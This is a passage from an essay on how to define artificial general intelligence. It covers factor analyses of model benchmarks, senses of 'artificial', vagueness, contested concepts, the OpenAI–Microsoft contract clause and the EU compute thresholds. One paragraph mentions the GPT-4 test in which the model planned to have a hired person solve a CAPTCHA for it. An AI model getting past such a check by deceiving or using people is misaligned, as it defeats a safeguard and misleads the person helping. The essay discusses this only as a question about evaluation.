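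Physical evidence doesn't settle the matter either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that *g* is correlated with the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but a thicker cortex could help one general ability or a thousand small ones. He was describing a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks there is no coherent concept of superintelligence. Sarah Constantin had pointed out in response that Pinker defends *g* as a statistic. These positions are consistent, because *g* describes how people differ on tests that people can take, and those differences don't determine what a mind far outside the human range would be like.

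Correlations between people's test scores don't determine how general one person's mind is. A thousand identical copies of a brilliant person would all get the same scores, apart from chance. With no real differences to analyse, psychologists would find no *g* factor among them, though each copy would be as intelligent as the original.

### A common factor in language models

Researchers have run the same kind of analysis on language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores. But many models on such leaderboards are modified copies of the same few originals, so there were far fewer than 1,232 independent cases. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan,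 Maddison and Hashimoto found a similar pattern among about 80 models, with one component accounting for roughly 80% of the variation and three for about 97%.

Ryan Burnell and three co-authors got a less unified result in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023). They found three factors in scores from 29 models on 27 tasks, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The exact number of factors may not be reliable, because 29 models is a small sample for so many tasks. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), Ilić and Gilles Gignac used 591 models and 12 tests. They found a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing, but left open whether the general factor was intelligence or only achievement.

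More recent work also finds one large factor that leaves some of the variation in scores unexplained. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reported a second component that distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively strong at acting on a computer and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Scores on Hernández-Orallo's letter-series test fit the same pattern, correlating strongly but not perfectly with Epoch's index.

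These factors are useful for prediction, since a new model that does well on several benchmarks will probably do well on another of a similar kind. But they are no better evidence of a single underlying ability than *g* is in people, and the alternative explanation is even simpler. A company might sell a bundle of three separate programs, for translation, arithmetic and chess. On tests of those three skills, the cheap bundle scores 20, 30 and 40, the standard one 50, 60 and 70, and the expensive one 80, 90 and 100. A single factor, which reflects only how much the company spent on each bundle, explains every difference between the bundles, although the programs share no code.

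Training budgets could have the same effect on language models. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its general factor. Comparing models that cost about the same to train would help test this. If the correlations between test scores disappeared, spending would be the likely cause. Any correlations that remained would need another explanation, which could still be Thomson's overlapping abilities.

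Experiments would be better evidence than correlations. Researchers could train copies of one model on different subjects, say geometry for one and contract law for another, and test both on everything else. If training in each subject improved performance in the other, that would be a good reason to think the two draw on something in common. In people, practising a memory game mostly improves performance at that game and similar ones.

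## What "artificial" adds and excludes

Researchers argue much less about "artificial" than about "general" or "intelligence", and Wang thought the word hardly mattered. He is mostly right, because nearly every system proposed as an AGI is a digital computer program that isn't alive and that people made and use as a tool. But in unusual cases a system has only some of these properties. Some critics also argue that no program could be generally intelligent, because only living things can have goals of their own.

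### Artificial light and artificial flowers

The philosopher Robert Sokolowski pointed out that artificial light really does light up a room, whereas an artificial flower is just paper made to look like a flower. So "artificial" may mean only that people made something, or it may also mean that the thing is an imitation. People disagree about which sense applies to AI because some think machines can really think, while others think AI programs only give an illusion of thought. Sokolowski added that this is hard to settle by looking, because thinking is less visible than light, and even in conversation we can't always tell whether someone is thinking or reciting by rote.

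The philosopher John Haugeland preferred "synthetic" to "artificial" because a synthetic diamond is a real diamond, while an imitation diamond isn't. Goertzel said in the AI Podcast Clips interview that he and Joscha Bach also prefer "synthetic intelligence", though it never caught on. The word avoids any suggestion of fakery, but calling a chatbot a synthetic intelligence assumes that it is intelligent.

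"Artificial" can also mean "not biological". Calderonio lists a definition of AGI from Korteling and colleagues that begins with "non-biological capacities". Goertzel objected that "artificial" suggests a tool and not an agent, but something can be both. A guide dog acts on its own judgment, and its owner still uses it to get across town. "Tool" describes how people use a thing, so a machine could become much more independent and still be a tool.

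Goertzel also dislikes the contrast between artificial and natural, because people and their machines are both part of nature. That is true, but we still need a word for what people make. The ordinary use of "artificial" is a bit arbitrary. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, notes that we call nests and hives natural even though birds and bees make them. Goertzel thinks evolved versus engineered is a different contrast, and that anyone who means it should say "engineered general intelligence".

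The AI pioneer Herbert Simon used "artificial" much more broadly. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996), he calls a phenomenon artificial if it is the way it is only because goals or purposes have moulded it to its environment. He applied this idea to organizations, then economics and later psychology. His definition helps explain why he studied companies, minds and computers together, but it can't distinguish an AGI from a person, whose thinking also adapts to goals.

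### Five hard cases

When Alan Turing asked whether machines can think, he wanted to exclude people "born in the usual manner" from the machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* also excludes people conceived by in vitro fertilization, and takes the claim that AI is possible to mean that intelligence can be "made, not grown". Excluding them seems sensible, because the technicians who help to conceive a child don't design how it will think. But the line between making and growing isn't always easy to draw.

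| | Made by people? | Not biological? | Only an imitation? | A tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons trained to play a game | only the set-up | no | no | yes |
| Brain emulation | yes | yes | disputed | if someone uses it as one |
| Program found by evolutionary search | indirectly | yes | disputed | yes |
| Model trained on human writing | yes | yes | disputed | yes |
| Team of people and machines | only the machines | only the machines | no | only the machines |

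In 2022, the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that human and mouse neurons in a dish had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled where the ball was and used the cells' activity to move the paddle. People built the set-up, but the neurons grew. Haugeland (1981) discussed a similar case in *Semantic engines*. He thought that a robot wired and programmed at IBM would probably be AI, while an android brewed from organic materials at the chemical company DuPont probably wouldn't. His test was whether the designers had specified the product as a computational structure, whatever it was made of. Nobody specified the neurons in the dish that way.

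**A brain emulation** would be a program that copied a particular brain, neuron by neuron. It would be artificial in that it was made and was not biological, but engineers would have designed only the copying process, not the brain itself, which evolved. Rapaport quotes a related worry from the philosopher Donald Davidson, that someone might reproduce a person's neural circuits in a computer without learning how or why the result had thoughts. Such a copy might be an AGI even if scientists learned little about intelligence from it.

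Evolutionary search fits Goertzel's contrast worst, because its results are both evolved and engineered. Nobody wrote the controllers that guided Lehman and Stanley's robots through the maze, but the researchers wrote the procedure that varied the controllers and selected among them. Romportl (2014) goes further in *Naturalness of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI can be natural if it is emergent, but that older, rule-based AI can't. His test is whether people can grasp the system in words. That seems to make naturalness depend on how much we know, since a controller would become less natural once an engineer explained it.

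**A model trained on human writing** is made and not biological, but much of what it can do comes from its training text. Sokolowski, writing long before such models existed, found writing a more useful comparison for AI than the brain. Travellers can still learn from a neon "Hotel" sign after the person who put it up has left, and he described AI as setting in motion the thinking that writing contains. On this view, a language model is less separate from human intelligence than "artificial" suggests. It doesn't follow that the model only imitates thought, since a model that writes a correct proof of a new theorem has proved it.

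**A team of people and machines** is artificial in Simon's sense, because it is an organization with a purpose. Rapaport thinks such hybrids are arguably more likely to succeed than computers alone. But if a team could be an AGI, a hospital with good software might already be one. The people in it were generally intelligent without the software, so the hospital's success is weak evidence of the machines' intelligence.

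Rapaport would replace "artificial" with "computational". This term includes the emulation, the evolved program and the language model, and excludes the neurons and the team. It suits someone asking whether a computer can think, but it would exclude an intelligent machine that didn't compute in the usual sense, which most people would probably still call AI. He considers a broader meaning that would cover, for example, computing with DNA, but warns that the more a system depends on its chemistry, the closer it comes to being natural.

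### Whether only living things can have goals of their own

The strongest case for a difference in kind comes from biology. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living things make themselves and therefore have goals of their own, while algorithms only mimic this. He, Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman had made a similar argument earlier.

Jaeger begins with the cell, whose metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shape, which requires the right mixture of substances inside the cell. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain that mixture, and the pumps are made of folded proteins. Each part therefore helps to produce the others, which biologists call *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A candle flame also organizes itself, but it doesn't build the structures that keep it going, so for Jaeger self-organization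 alone is not enough.

A system that produces itself has a basic goal that nobody gave it, which is to go on existing. To achieve it, the system must act, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. Jaeger says this requires neither thought nor intention. An algorithm, by contrast, gets its instructions, objective and data from people, even if the objective is as broad as completing phrases in some language. Jaeger's definition of general intelligence includes setting and adjusting one's own goals, so he concludes that algorithms are extremely unlikely to have it.

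Jaeger thinks a robot body wouldn't help. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because its DNA encodes the enzymes that read it. He also argues that a program operates in a "small world" where everything is already well defined, while organisms have to work out which problems they face from scarce and misleading information.

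One reply is that Jaeger's argument is against algorithms, not against *artificial* general intelligence. If people assembled a living cell from chemicals, it would be artificial in the sense that they made it, and by Jaeger's reasoning it would have its own goals. He predicts that if anyone creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory. His argument would exclude an emulation of a brain but not necessarily a brain that scientists grew.

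It is also unclear what self-production has to do with *general* intelligence. Bacteria produce themselves but aren't generally intelligent, so people must have something more, and Jaeger would need to show that a system can't have this without producing itself. He connects the two mainly through his definition. Someone who, like Gubrud, defines AGI by the work it can take over could accept everything Jaeger writes about cells and still expect AGI. Jaeger grants that algorithms may do better than people at particular cognitive tasks. Calderonio also denies that machines act, but he distinguishes complex organisms by their ability to choose not to respond to an input, and he doesn't count bacteria as complex organisms.

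The origin of a goal may matter less than Jaeger thinks. A bacterium didn't choose to seek sugar, since natural selection gave it that tendency. Jaeger can answer that natural selection isn't an agent, so the bacterium isn't working on anyone's behalf. That is a real difference, and it may matter in deciding who is responsible for what a machine does. But if an engineer built a robot that keeps its battery charged, and an identical robot came together by accident in a scrapyard, the two could do exactly the same things, even though nobody gave the second one its goal.

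Rapaport replies more broadly that only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that some part of cognition isn't computable, and that no such argument has been generally accepted. Jaeger cites mathematical arguments, by the biologist Robert Rosen and others, that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. Even if these arguments are right, the missing part might not matter for intelligence. Rapaport regards the electrochemistry of neurons as one way of carrying out cognition, not as part of cognition itself. He claims that nobody knows of a logical reason why AI can't succeed, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it will.

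Some enthusiasts make the stronger claim that every physical process is a computation, so organisms must already be computers. Jaeger replies persuasively that Turing's model of computation describes a person calculating by rote, and that a computer's ability to simulate a process doesn't mean the process computes anything. Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production. For example, von Neumann's cellular automata, which are grids of squares that change according to simple rules, can generate patterns that produce themselves. But a simulation of a living cell doesn't take in food as a living cell does.

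Simulating other activities amounts to doing them. Rapaport points out that a program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is good. He and Jaeger disagree largely about whether intelligence is more like composing or more like eating. Solving problems seems to be like composing, because a correct answer is correct whatever produced it. Having a stake in one's own survival may well be more like eating. Jaeger's argument is therefore much better at showing that today's programs aren't alive than at showing what they will be unable to do.

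Jaeger's claims about ability are also hard to test. He thinks algorithms can't set goals, use common sense, deal with ambiguity or create new ways of representing what they know. But if someone writes "Meet me at the bank" and a chatbot asks whether they mean the riverbank, it has dealt with ambiguity as a person would. Jaeger can call this mimicry, but then no behaviour could prove him wrong. Programs also may not be limited to a smaller world than people are. A camera can give a program input its designers never thought of, and our eyes also turn light into a fixed kind of signal before the brain receives it.

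### Which helpers count as part of the machine

In practice, "artificial" matters most when someone has to decide what counts as part of the machine. For example, Katja Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers when "unaided machines" will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Unaided" excludes teams of people and machines, but it leaves other cases open.

The word must exclude human help during the task. It can't exclude every human contribution, because people built the machine and wrote the text it learned from, and human workers had teachers too. Nor should it exclude pressing the start button, the contribution Calderonio emphasizes, since employers also tell their staff when to begin.

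Whether outside help counts against an AI system depends on what the test is for. In the GPT-4 experiment, the testers told the model, among other hints, that a hired worker could solve the CAPTCHA. Calderonio still says GPT-4 worked out the plan with minimal human intervention. The worker's help invalidates the result if the test is whether GPT-4 can solve a CAPTCHA itself. If the test is whether it can get past one by any means, hiring someone is fair because a person could do that too, but the testers' hints undermine the result.

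A machine can also greatly change a job without being able to do it on its own. Suppose a translator needs an hour for each of 100 letters. A program translates them all in seconds, but ten of its translations are wrong and it doesn't flag which ones. The translator spends five minutes checking each letter and an hour redoing each bad one, which takes 1,100 minutes instead of 6,000. The program saves 82% of the translator's time, but it fails any definition that requires it to translate all the letters correctly without help.

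Tools and outside memory are easier to classify, at least when they are software. A database is a machine, so a program that consults one is still an unaided machine, as is a program that stores its own notes in a file. But if clerks correct the database by hand every evening, the program depends on people, even if nobody intervenes during the day. A tester could measure that dependence by stopping the corrections for a month and tracking how quickly the program's answers get worse.

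## What vagueness means for identifying AGI

People can agree on what a machine does and how much human help it gets, and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. The vagueness of the term, which they often blame, is only one of four problems behind such disagreements, and solving one does little to solve the others.

### Vague, ambiguous, unweighted or disputed

A term is *vague* if it has no sharp cut-off on a single scale. Suppose testers list 1,000 tasks that people do and count how many a program can do. If AGI means being able to do enough of them, a program that can do 990 clearly qualifies and one that can do 10 clearly doesn't. A program that can do 740 may be a *borderline case*, where even competent speakers who know all the facts can't clearly say whether the term applies.

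A term is *ambiguous* if it has several senses. Mara and Tom used "AGI" in different senses when they disagreed about the program they tested for a month. She cared how many tasks it could handle, and he cared whether it could still learn. The program met her definition and clearly failed his, so it wasn't a borderline case of either.

AGI may also have several dimensions that nobody has agreed how to weight. Suppose Archivist remembers everything it reads but reasons badly, and Solver reasons well but remembers little. Most people who can't rank the two by intelligence still couldn't if Archivist's memory got slightly better. The philosopher Ruth Chang takes this as a reason not to call them equally intelligent, because if they were exactly equal, the improvement would make Archivist the more intelligent of the two. She calls this relation *parity*. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*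 (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies her idea to the design of safe AI systems. It argues that mathematics alone can't settle such cases and that the people affected have to deliberate about them.

People can also disagree about what is worth achieving. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, describe intelligence as a *thick concept*, meaning that to call behaviour intelligent is both to describe it and to judge it desirable. One of their examples is physical work. Morris and colleagues leave it out of their levels of AGI, but a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee. In another test, from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Someone who values nursing above trading could object to this test even if every machine's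 result were clear. But not every such choice reflects a deep value, since a laboratory may leave out physical tasks because robots are expensive.

### One task more or less

The heap paradox is an ancient Greek puzzle about vagueness. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, so it seems that no amount of sand is a heap. The same reasoning works on the list of 1,000 tasks:

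1. A program that can do all 1,000 tasks can do enough to be an AGI.
2. One task never makes the difference between enough and not enough.
3. Therefore a program that can do none of the tasks can do enough to be an AGI.

Applying the second step a thousand times leads from the first line to the third. The argument also works in reverse. A program that can do only one task isn't an AGI, and one more task never makes the difference, so a program that can do all 1,000 isn't an AGI either. The second step must be false, but denying it seems to commit us to an exact minimum number of tasks for an AGI. If that number is 731, learning to fold napkins could turn a program that can do 730 tasks into an AGI.

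Some philosophers, most prominently Timothy Williamson, accept that there is an exact number but say that nobody can know it. In Williamson's view, the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but slightly different usage would have put the boundary somewhere else, and nobody would have noticed. Anyone who guessed 731 and was right would have been lucky. This view also explains why the argument's second step is tempting. If the boundary is equally likely to be at any of the 1,000 steps, each step has a 99.9% chance of not crossing it, even though one of them must.

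Williamson's view lets us keep ordinary logic, in which every program either is an AGI or isn't. But it is hard to believe for a term that researchers and companies have used in conflicting ways for only about 25 years. It isn't clear how such usage could set the boundary at 731 rather than 732, and testers couldn't use a boundary that nobody can find.

Another treatment, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, uses *precisifications*, the permissible ways of making a vague term exact. A claim is true if it holds on every precisification, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise unsettled. Suppose the permissible minimums for an AGI are 600, 700, 800 and 900 tasks. Under each minimum, there is a point where a single task makes the difference between being an AGI and not being one, so the second step of the paradox is false. But that point is different for each minimum, so nobody has to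 say where the real boundary is.

Critics are right that it is odd for "there is a cut-off" to be true when no particular number is the cut-off, but people often say similar things. For example, a guest can promise to bring a bottle of wine without promising any particular bottle.

### A program that passes three tests of four

Suppose a program can do 850 of the tasks, so it passes the tests set at 600, 700 and 800 but fails the one set at 900. On Fine's approach, the claim that it is an AGI is unsettled.

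That doesn't make the claim 75% true, or 75% likely. If someone added five more permissible minimums between 600 and 650, the program would pass eight of nine tests, but the claim would be no more settled. More testing won't settle it either, because the testers already know that the program can do 850 tasks. The claim could become true if engineers taught the program another 50 tasks, or if people decided that 900 was never a reasonable minimum. Newspapers might report either change as the arrival of AGI, though the program would have improved only in the first case.

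Many other claims about the program are settled. If it is an AGI, so is any program that can do everything it can and more. If it can eventually do 900 tasks, it will be an AGI on every permissible reading of the term, so its developers can aim for that without knowing where the boundary is.

Fine's approach still requires someone to decide which minimums are permissible, such as whether 950 is too strict. There is no sharp line for that decision either, so some vagueness remains. The approach is also less useful when the tests measure different things. If a program can do most office work but can't learn anything new, calling its status "unsettled" hides that it clearly passes one test and clearly fails another.

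### Driving towards a blurred region

Irving compared the approach to AGI in 2026 with driving towards a region with blurred edges. Suppose a family is driving to the Alps. When they are 500 kilometres away, they all agree that they haven't arrived. In the foothills, one child says they have arrived and another says they haven't, though both see the same hills. Among the high peaks, they all agree that they have arrived.

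The four minimums produce the same pattern. A program that can do 100 tasks meets none of them, so people with different standards all say no. They begin to disagree once it passes 600 tasks, and agree again after it passes 900. We should therefore expect disagreement to grow as a vague target gets closer, even if nobody is confused or dishonest.

OpenAI's own executives disagreed in this way around the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Huxiu's column *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) collects three answers they gave within ten days. President Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI wasn't quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Chief research officer Mark Chen said the company had come 80% of the way, which makes sense only if there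 is an agreed end point.

The disagreement over whether Astra is AGI is evidence that it is neither clearly AGI nor clearly something else. It doesn't establish Huxiu's conclusion that AGI hasn't arrived, which assumes that a real arrival would have ended the argument.

Irving's comparison fits vagueness better than ambiguity. If two passengers want to visit different places called Newport, driving further won't help them agree.

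### Whether the argument can ever end

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that competent, reasonable people can disagree forever about some concepts, such as art and democracy. He called these *essentially contested concepts*. He imagined a league that names as champions the team that plays best, not the one that scores most. Some supporters care most about speed and others about strategy, and each group thinks its own team deserves the title.

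Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, thinks "intelligence", and so "general intelligence", has several of the features Gallie described. The term expresses approval, it describes something with many parts, and new cases can change how people apply it. Rival groups also know that others dispute their use of the term, and they use the dispute to their advantage. Gallie also required rivals to recognize a common exemplar, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one.

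Human beings are the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that their intelligence is general, and they aren't artificial. Another difference is that nearly everyone who argues about democracy wants the word for their own side, while several people in AI would happily give up "AGI". According to Huxiu, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, finds it too much like science fiction and prefers "powerful AI". So Gallie's account seems to fit "intelligence" better than "AGI", which is partly a technical label that people can replace.

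Aguilera Briones predicts from this partial fit that more evidence about what machines can do won't end the dispute by itself. If AGI were merely vague, the dispute should fade once a machine passed every test people now consider reasonable. If critics instead found new things to value, that would support Gallie's account.

### Rating the definitions

Aguilera Briones doesn't propose another definition. His framework, DAF-AGI, rates existing ones by how well they would work as a public standard for deciding whether a system is an AGI. It gives each definition a low, partial or high rating on five criteria:

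- **Test:** could competent people apply it and agree on the result?
- **Breadth:** does it require a wide range of abilities, fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions?
- **Autonomy:** does it specify whether the system must set its own goals?
- **Standard:** does it specify what the system has to match, such as which people?
- **Stability:** do old results still mean the same thing after someone revises the rule?

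A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies success, who can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones doesn't combine any of this into a total, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to expose.

He then applied the definitions to the claim that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. His evidence came from 2024 and 2025.

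| Kind of definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability | Are the systems AGIs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at tasks | partial | low | low | low | low | yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Able to replace workers (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | unclear without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of ability (Morris and colleagues) | partial | high | high | partial | partial | no, only "Emerging" |
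| Full range of an adult's abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |

He also considered the position that no single definition is possible or desirable. It gets a low rating on the test and no rating on the other criteria, because it doesn't offer a threshold to rate.

The claim is appealing partly because the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests the full range of an adult's abilities. But the claim only requires a machine to win on many separate tasks, and an adult with severe amnesia could also beat most people at many tasks.

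The poor ratings for the first kind of definition partly reflect the example used to represent it, which Aguilera Briones wrote himself to capture a common way of talking. Morris and colleagues also compare machines' performance with people's, but he put their more careful definition in a different group. If he had used it to represent the first group, that group would have rated much higher.

The verdicts also need updating. The "no" for efficient learning was based on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. Huxiu reports that on a newer ARC test, which uses unfamiliar games, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

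The main limitation is that Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim, set the criteria and did all the rating himself. He accepts that this can show his framework is coherent but not that other people would get the same results with it. He regrouped the definitions by whether they are based on output or the capacity behind it, and the groups still gave different results for the claim, but he doesn't regard this as an independent test because he designed both groupings. A better test would be to have a dozen people who don't know his ratings apply the same rules, and then compare their answers.

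He also applies his audit to himself, disclosing that his research on how countries govern algorithms would benefit if institutions adopted the framework. He argues that the framework doesn't certify any system as an AGI, so he has no stake in whether one passes. That is fair, though he admits a stake in his conclusion that nobody can properly judge the claim as it stands.

### Giving up AGI as a goal

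Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues think researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. Besides the illusion of consensus, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues identify five other traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- *Supercharging bad science.* When researchers don't say exactly what they are looking for, they can read almost any result as progress. They may also explore some data, find a pattern, and present it as if they had set out to test for it.
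- *Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers treat the choice of definition as purely technical when it depends on social and ethical judgments.
- *The goal lottery.* Money, fashion or luck can make a goal popular without good reasons for it. One example is chasing top benchmark scores because they bring funding and prestige.
- *Generality debt.* Developers say their system will be general and put off deciding what it is for. The phrase comes from "technical debt", the extra work programmers face later when they take shortcuts now.
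- *Normalized exclusion.* The people an AI system will affect, and experts in other fields, have little say in its goals. Few universities can afford the computing power to pursue alternatives.

They recommend that researchers choose specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more people in choosing them.

One reply is that a vague goal can still guide people. Doctors don't know exactly where health begins, but they know that a patient who can breathe unaided is healthier than one who can't. A goal needs to rule out some directions and let people recognize progress, but it doesn't need a precise end point. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues seem to accept something like this, because they suggest that if the field must have a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, which is at least as vague and disputed as AGI.

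Their case against ambiguity is stronger. If two laboratories have aims as different as those Wang listed, such as copying the brain and solving practical problems, the shared name doesn't guide them, and each would do better to say what it is trying to build.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that Morris and colleagues arguably avoid one of the traps, the illusion of consensus, and that they can't rule out other definitions succeeding too. Still, they think the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. This may well be true, but they don't measure it. They also don't show that dropping the term "AGI" would help much, since researchers chased benchmark scores and ignored outsiders in projects unrelated to AGI too. One test would be to check whether papers that aim at AGI make more claims that later fail than similar papers that don't.

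### Writing AGI into a contract

Another response is to keep the term and choose a threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft tried this, with billions of dollars at stake. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

The trial between Elon Musk and Altman made public the 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, so it has the same uncertainty about what "most" means. Aguilera Briones writes that, according to public reporting, OpenAI would initially decide whether it had met the definition.

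In 2023, the two companies reportedly added a financial test, under which AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. The evidence for this is a report by The Information, quoted by Willison and based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. OpenAI's public announcements about the partnership in October 2025 and April 2026 don't mention the figure.

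The profit threshold is imprecise. Fletcher and Khan ask whether the AI would have to create the profit itself or whether ordinary product sales would count. The time allowed also matters, because a product that earns $1 billion a year would reach the total in a century without improving. Fletcher and Khan add that, under such a threshold, both companies may benefit from postponing a decision or keeping the system's abilities unclear.

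OpenAI (2025) announced in October of that year that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the panel:

| | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | when the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | in 2032, with or without AGI |

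The announcement didn't name the panel's members or specify their test. A panel can still settle a dispute about a vague term, as courts do when they decide whether a driver took reasonable care. A verdict that AGI had been reached would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, even if there was no fact about exactly where AGI begins. But the companies had opposing financial interests in the verdict.

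A few months before this agreement, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* points out. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) published an amendment to the agreement. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft published the same terms. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the companies didn't say why they had changed the terms or whether the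 panel still had any role. Willison is probably right about the payments and the licence, and according to Huxiu, Brockman confirmed in September that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement.

The companies may have made the change for reasons unrelated to the definition, but it put calendar dates in place of an event they might have argued about for years.

### A legal line based on computing power

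The European Union's AI Act also needs a threshold, though for "general-purpose AI models" rather than AGI. It defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Both criteria are vague, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a rule of thumb. A model counts if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

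The number is only an indicator. A model that can only transcribe speech may exceed it and still not count as general-purpose, because it isn't general. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities powerful enough to bring extra duties, but the developer can argue that its model lacks them.

Computing power is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. If one model took 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and engineers then found a way to train an equally capable one with a tenth as many, the new model would fall below the threshold even though it was just as general.

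This matters less for a law than it would have for the contract. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour doesn't mean that 49 is safe and 51 is dangerous, but most people accept a somewhat arbitrary line because they need to know what the rule is. Aguilera Briones notes that some false alarms are reasonable with a definition meant to trigger precautions, but not with one meant to give a final verdict. A developer whose model is wrongly classified has to do some paperwork, whereas a wrong verdict on AGI could have cost OpenAI or Microsoft billions.

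Governments also have to consider who sets the threshold. Aguilera Briones calls countries that adopt other people's thresholds *definition-takers*. He cites an index of 19 Latin American countries that together produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its investment in AI. He doesn't think each should write its own definition, since shared standards save money and make results comparable. But he wants them to have enough expertise to challenge a borrowed threshold, check whether a system meets it, and reject revisions that don't suit them. A ministry with a few good engineers could do this for a limit on computing power, but would find it much harder to check a company's claim that its system outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

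## How rival definitions measure and forecast the same progress

A contract can set a threshold for AGI, but people who publicly announce that AGI has arrived can use any definition, or none. The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Testers have tried it in enough ways to show how one model can meet some definitions but not others. The choice of definition also changes when forecasters expect AGI, sometimes by decades.

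### Claims before Astra

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, had already declared that AGI had arrived. As Musser reports, they pointed out that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas accepts that developers train these models on one task, predicting the next word, but he thinks doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world.

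Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language and reasoning aren't as cleanly separated in language models. His case depends on models handling a wide range of requests, not on their resembling brains.

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. In their view, a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect or think like a person, and no person is good at everything. This is a good reply to critics who treat every mistake as disqualifying, but it doesn't address the objection of someone like Tom, who accepted that a program was broad and objected that it had stopped learning.

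### What Brockman and Huang said

At Astra's launch on 3 September, Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that "the AGI era" had begun, and that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Brockman shared the post and left open whether the credit belonged to Astra, the previous model or the next one.

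Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Kahn, 2026). If he was right then, Astra can't be the model that brought about AGI.

The AGI Society, which publishes the field's journal, notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold for his claim. OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results at the launch but didn't use the term AGI, according to The Next Web (2026).

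Gary Marcus called Huang's post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra hadn't achieved AGI because there was no stable definition to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a better reason to withhold judgment than to conclude that Astra isn't AGI, though anyone who picks one definition can compare it with the evidence.

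### Learning unfamiliar games

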